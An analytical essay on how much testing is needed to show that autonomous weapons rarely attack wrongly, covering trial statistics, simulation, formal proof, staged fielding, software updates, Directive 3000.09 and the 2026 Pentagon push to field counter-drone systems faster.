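By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one wrongful attack across the 13,000 targets struck in Iran.

A single failure makes the task considerably longer.

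| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 78,000 |

At 20 trials a day, 30,000 trials take more than four years. Engineers rarely rely on trial counts alone, though. The F-16's ground-collision system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure, which by the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 560. People trust the system more than that figure alone would justify because they also understand the physics of a pull-up. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a trained model classifies a crew as still fighting.

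The rule also gives one figure for all the trials together. If crews surrender in 1 per cent of the 30,000 trials, the test contains only 300 surrenders. A clean record then shows only that the weapon kills fewer than about 1 in 100 surrendering crews, a limit a hundred times weaker than the figure for all the trials.

### Why war breaks the conditions

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Test ranges make independence hard to achieve because testers use the same vehicles and the same ground again and again. If they run *m* trials at each site, and results at the same site have a correlation of *r*, the trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

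> *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 100 trials at each of 300 sites and a correlation of 0.1 between trials at the same site, the 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 2,750 independent ones. The failure rate they can rule out rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Adding sites helps much more than adding flights at existing ones, but building a new mock village takes far longer than flying another circuit.

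Making the test resemble real use is harder, because the enemy partly decides what the weapon encounters. Suppose a particular pattern of tarpaulins makes the software attack the wrong vehicle half the time, but is so rare that it never appeared in the test. An enemy who discovers the pattern can use it to draw attacks onto civilian vehicles or waste the army's weapons. If the pattern is present in only 1 per cent of attacks, the rate of wrong attacks rises to at least 1 in 200, about fifty times the rate the test seemed to guarantee. Distribution shift can also happen by accident, but an enemy looks for the shift that does the most damage.

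### What simulation, proof and staged fielding add

Each of these methods provides evidence that flights over a range cannot, and each depends on a different assumption.

Simulation makes large numbers affordable. A computer can run a million attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a family walking into the blast area. The assumption is that the simulator includes everything that matters. Let *u* be the share of real situations that the simulator leaves out or gets badly wrong. After *n* clean simulated trials, the most that testers can claim about the real failure rate is that it is below roughly:

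> (1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

If *u* is 2 per cent, a million clean trials still leave a possible failure rate of about 2 per cent, and more trials would not lower it. The Eastport panel called checking a simulation against reality essential and often overlooked. It recommended several simulators that could be checked against one another, with independent people to validate them. But simulators built from the same intelligence about the enemy may all leave out the same things. A good check is to use the simulator to predict the results of range tests before running them, though this only covers situations that a range can reproduce.

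Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input, which no number of trials can do. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long, but in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. The run-time monitors that keep an aircraft inside a boundary are good candidates for this kind of proof.

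His other objection has held up much better. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers can specify "never release a weapon outside this area". They could also prove that the software never attacks an object labelled "surrendered", but that proof wouldn't protect the crew at the farm if the perception layer labelled them "person". Proofs about physical systems also assume that the equations match the machine, and in the X-62A tests the match was not exact.

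Staged fielding means giving the weapon more freedom in stages. An aircraft might first fly with its weapons locked while officers compare its proposed attacks with their own decisions. Later an operator might approve each attack, then only supervise, and finally let the aircraft fly alone. The early stages expose the software to real terrain and a real enemy while a person still makes the decisions. They also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

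The method assumes that the early stages resemble the later ones. An enemy has little reason to reveal his best deception against an aircraft that cannot fire. It also assumes that the army finds out when the weapon was wrong. If investigators detect a share *c* of wrongful attacks, a clean record of *n* attacks supports only a failure rate below about:

> 3 / (*c* × *n*)

A drone that destroys a vehicle behind enemy lines often destroys the best evidence of what the vehicle was, and the army may never reach the wreck. If the army detects one wrongful attack in ten, 30,000 attacks with no known mistakes show that the rate of wrongful attacks is below 1 in 1,000, not below 1 in 10,000 as they would if it detected every one.

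### Updates and old evidence

All this evidence applies to only one version of the software. Parnas observed that programmers often create new problems when they correct old ones. Retraining a model is riskier in this respect than editing a program, because it can change many of the model's internal numbers at once. For example, training on new pictures of tanks in snow may improve the model's results in winter but also change how it labels tractors in summer.

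A small chance of a serious new fault can use up the whole margin of safety. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an update introduces a fault, and that the fault causes a wrongful attack in 1 per cent of cases. The expected failure rate then rises by:

> 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

This is as large as the entire failure rate that 30,000 trials had ruled out for the old version.

An army could avoid the problem by never updating its software, but the software would go out of date as the enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage or tactics every 90 days and a full retest takes 60. Even if the army notices each change and retrains the model immediately, its software is both tested and up to date for only 30 of every 90 days. If the enemy makes changes at least every 60 days, the army never has software that is both tested and up to date.

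| Update policy | Effect on the evidence | Response to a new enemy tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the software | Test results still describe the software, but not the current war | None |
| Update and repeat the full test | Strong evidence for every version | Slow |
| Update and rerun a set of old cases | Shows only that the old cases still pass | Fast |
| Retrain perception but leave the monitor unchanged | The proof about the monitor survives, but the evidence about labels does not | Fast |

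Rerunning old cases takes little effort and catches many mistakes. But developers gradually learn which cases are in the set and adjust the software until it passes them, so passing becomes weaker evidence of how it will handle new ones. Keeping the monitor unchanged is probably the best compromise for limits on time and area, but it doesn't help with recognising a surrender, which depends on the part of the system that keeps changing.

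### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the directive addresses several of these problems. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic testing, to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The design must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Any change after the initial operational tests requires new checks that the safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service explains that this includes changes that result from machine learning.

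In the senior review before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three officials must confirm, among other things, that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

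Some weapons do not need this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although lawyers must still examine the weapon.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no required number of trials, which is understandable because one figure would not suit both a ship's gun and the aircraft over the farm. But officials can therefore approve a weapon after 300 trials or 30,000, and the public may never learn how many were run. The requirement to test against an adapting enemy is sound, but people from the same army have to play the enemy, so the test is limited by their budget and imagination.

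### The pressure for speed

On 28 September 2026, after drones had repeatedly flown over American bases, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delays in handling requests as operational risks.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* details the changes. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork. They must accept relevant test results from other services. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if nobody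 answers within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

A corrected version followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

Before these rules, an official who held up a request might have faced no consequences if a drone then struck the base. Now she has to explain every refusal in writing. But an official with honest doubts about a test may find it easier to approve the request, particularly if she doesn't have to defend approvals in the same way.

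The memorandum also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This sensibly removes duplicate work when two services buy the same jammer. For a weapon with a trained model, it matters a great deal who judges whether a change is material, because retraining can change the weapon's decisions even if its casing, radar and name stay the same.

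However, the memorandum covers only defences against drones, which have nobody aboard, and many of these defences jam the drone or leave the decision to fire to a person. In the department's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials said that the rules on operational use had not changed and that the memorandum did not permit any compromise of public safety.

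Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September, is preparing the new command for drones and other uncrewed systems and developing a faster way to buy them. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter on 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts, MeriTalk reports. They promised that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper", but did not say in the letter when operational testing would begin.

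Combat is a more realistic test than a form, but combat performance usually means how often a weapon destroys what it attacks. If a weapon wrongly attacks in 1 per cent of cases, a unit that uses it for 50 attacks has about a 60 per cent chance of finding no wrongful ones, even if it investigates every attack. Companies also have a reason to tune their products for whatever the Pentagon counts, and destroyed vehicles are much easier to count than wrongful attacks.

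The National Law Review predicts that the office behind Project Agincourt will handle development testing and that a joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. People who use a weapon every day can test it quickly and know what matters in battle. But if the same organisation has to deploy a weapon on schedule and judge whether it is ready, bad test results could delay the deployment it is responsible for. The schedule is also tight, since the Army's guidance of 1 October calls for fielding autonomous combat vehicles and long-range weapons by the 2028 fiscal year.

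In 1983 Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge major weapons separately from the people who develop them. It reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The office kept its legal duties, but it has fewer people to examine a growing number of autonomous weapons.

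### Who bears the risk of early use

There is a case for speed, because people also die while a system awaits approval. A base without a working defence against drones may lose soldiers during every month of review. Keeping an autonomous aircraft on the ground doesn't make the village safe, because the army may shell the farm instead, with less accuracy. Field use also produces evidence that no test range can, including how a real enemy reacts. Parnas's own account supports this, since he thought software became reliable only through corrections in the field.

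Suppose a weapon saves *L* lives a month, testing it further takes *t* months, and the testing prevents *D* wrongful deaths a month over the *T* months that the weapon then serves. If all lives count equally, the delay is worthwhile when:

> *D* × *T* > *L* × *t*

If a weapon would save 10 lives a month, delaying it six months for testing means 60 more people die. If the weapon is then used for three years, the testing has to prevent nearly two wrongful deaths a month to make up for the delay. Testing may well not prevent that many if the weapon is a gun that shoots only at drones over a military base. But a weapon that attacks vehicles near villages could kill two people in one mistake at a farm, so preventing one such mistake a month would be enough.

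The lives saved, though, are mostly those of the army's own soldiers, who may want the weapon and can report when it goes wrong. Those wrongly killed are largely people like the farmer, who gains nothing from the experiment, did not agree to it, and may have no way to report a mistake. Medical researchers may not test an unproven treatment on people without their consent, even if it would help others later. The comparison with medicine is not exact, because war puts bystanders at risk without their consent anyway, but it explains why the total number of lives saved may not justify early use.

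Early use can go wrong even with simple targets and people in charge. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* recounts that in February 2026 border officers near Fort Bliss in Texas used a Pentagon laser against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the test with the civil aviation authority. Although this was human error rather than a failure of autonomy, testers could easily leave out lookalikes such as balloons, and airliners use the same airspace.

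A reasonable middle course is to limit early use according to how much evidence there is. After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of up to 1 per cent is still plausible. The expected number of wrongful attacks could therefore be up to about 0.2 if officials allow 20 attacks, and up to 20 if they allow 2,000. A time limit alone does not control this, because a busy unit can make 2,000 attacks in a month. Interim approvals would be much safer if they also limited the number of attacks and kept the weapon away from civilians.

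### What a sufficient safety case would contain

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For an autonomous weapon that nobody will supervise, it would need at least:

- A precise claim, naming the software version, the type of target, the area, the season and the highest acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. Someone outside the programme should set that rate.
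- The number of independent trials for each dangerous situation, such as a surrender or a civilian lookalike, instead of one total.
- Deception tests by people who have enough time and money and gain nothing if the weapon passes.
- Evidence that the simulator correctly predicted range tests that its makers had not seen.
- Every assumption behind each proof, with a way to detect during a flight that an assumption no longer holds.
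- A comparison with trained operators that covers the whole attack and not only perception.
- A rule on which updates cancel which evidence, and a date on which the approval expires even if nobody changes the software.
- A way for independent investigators to find wrongful attacks, with an estimate of how many they miss and a failure rate at which the army must withdraw the weapon.

The case should also record any objections, so that an investigator could find out what the official who accepted the remaining risk knew.

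A navy could probably complete most of this list for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because the navy can fire real missiles at a target vessel. But an enemy could later build a missile that the tests didn't cover, so the approval would need to expire.

Showing that the aircraft over the farm kills fewer than 1 in 10,000 surrendering crews would take about 30,000 independent, realistic test surrenders without a mistake. An army could settle for showing that it kills fewer than 1 in 100, which would take about 300, but an official would then have to approve a weapon that might kill one in every hundred crews that surrender to it.
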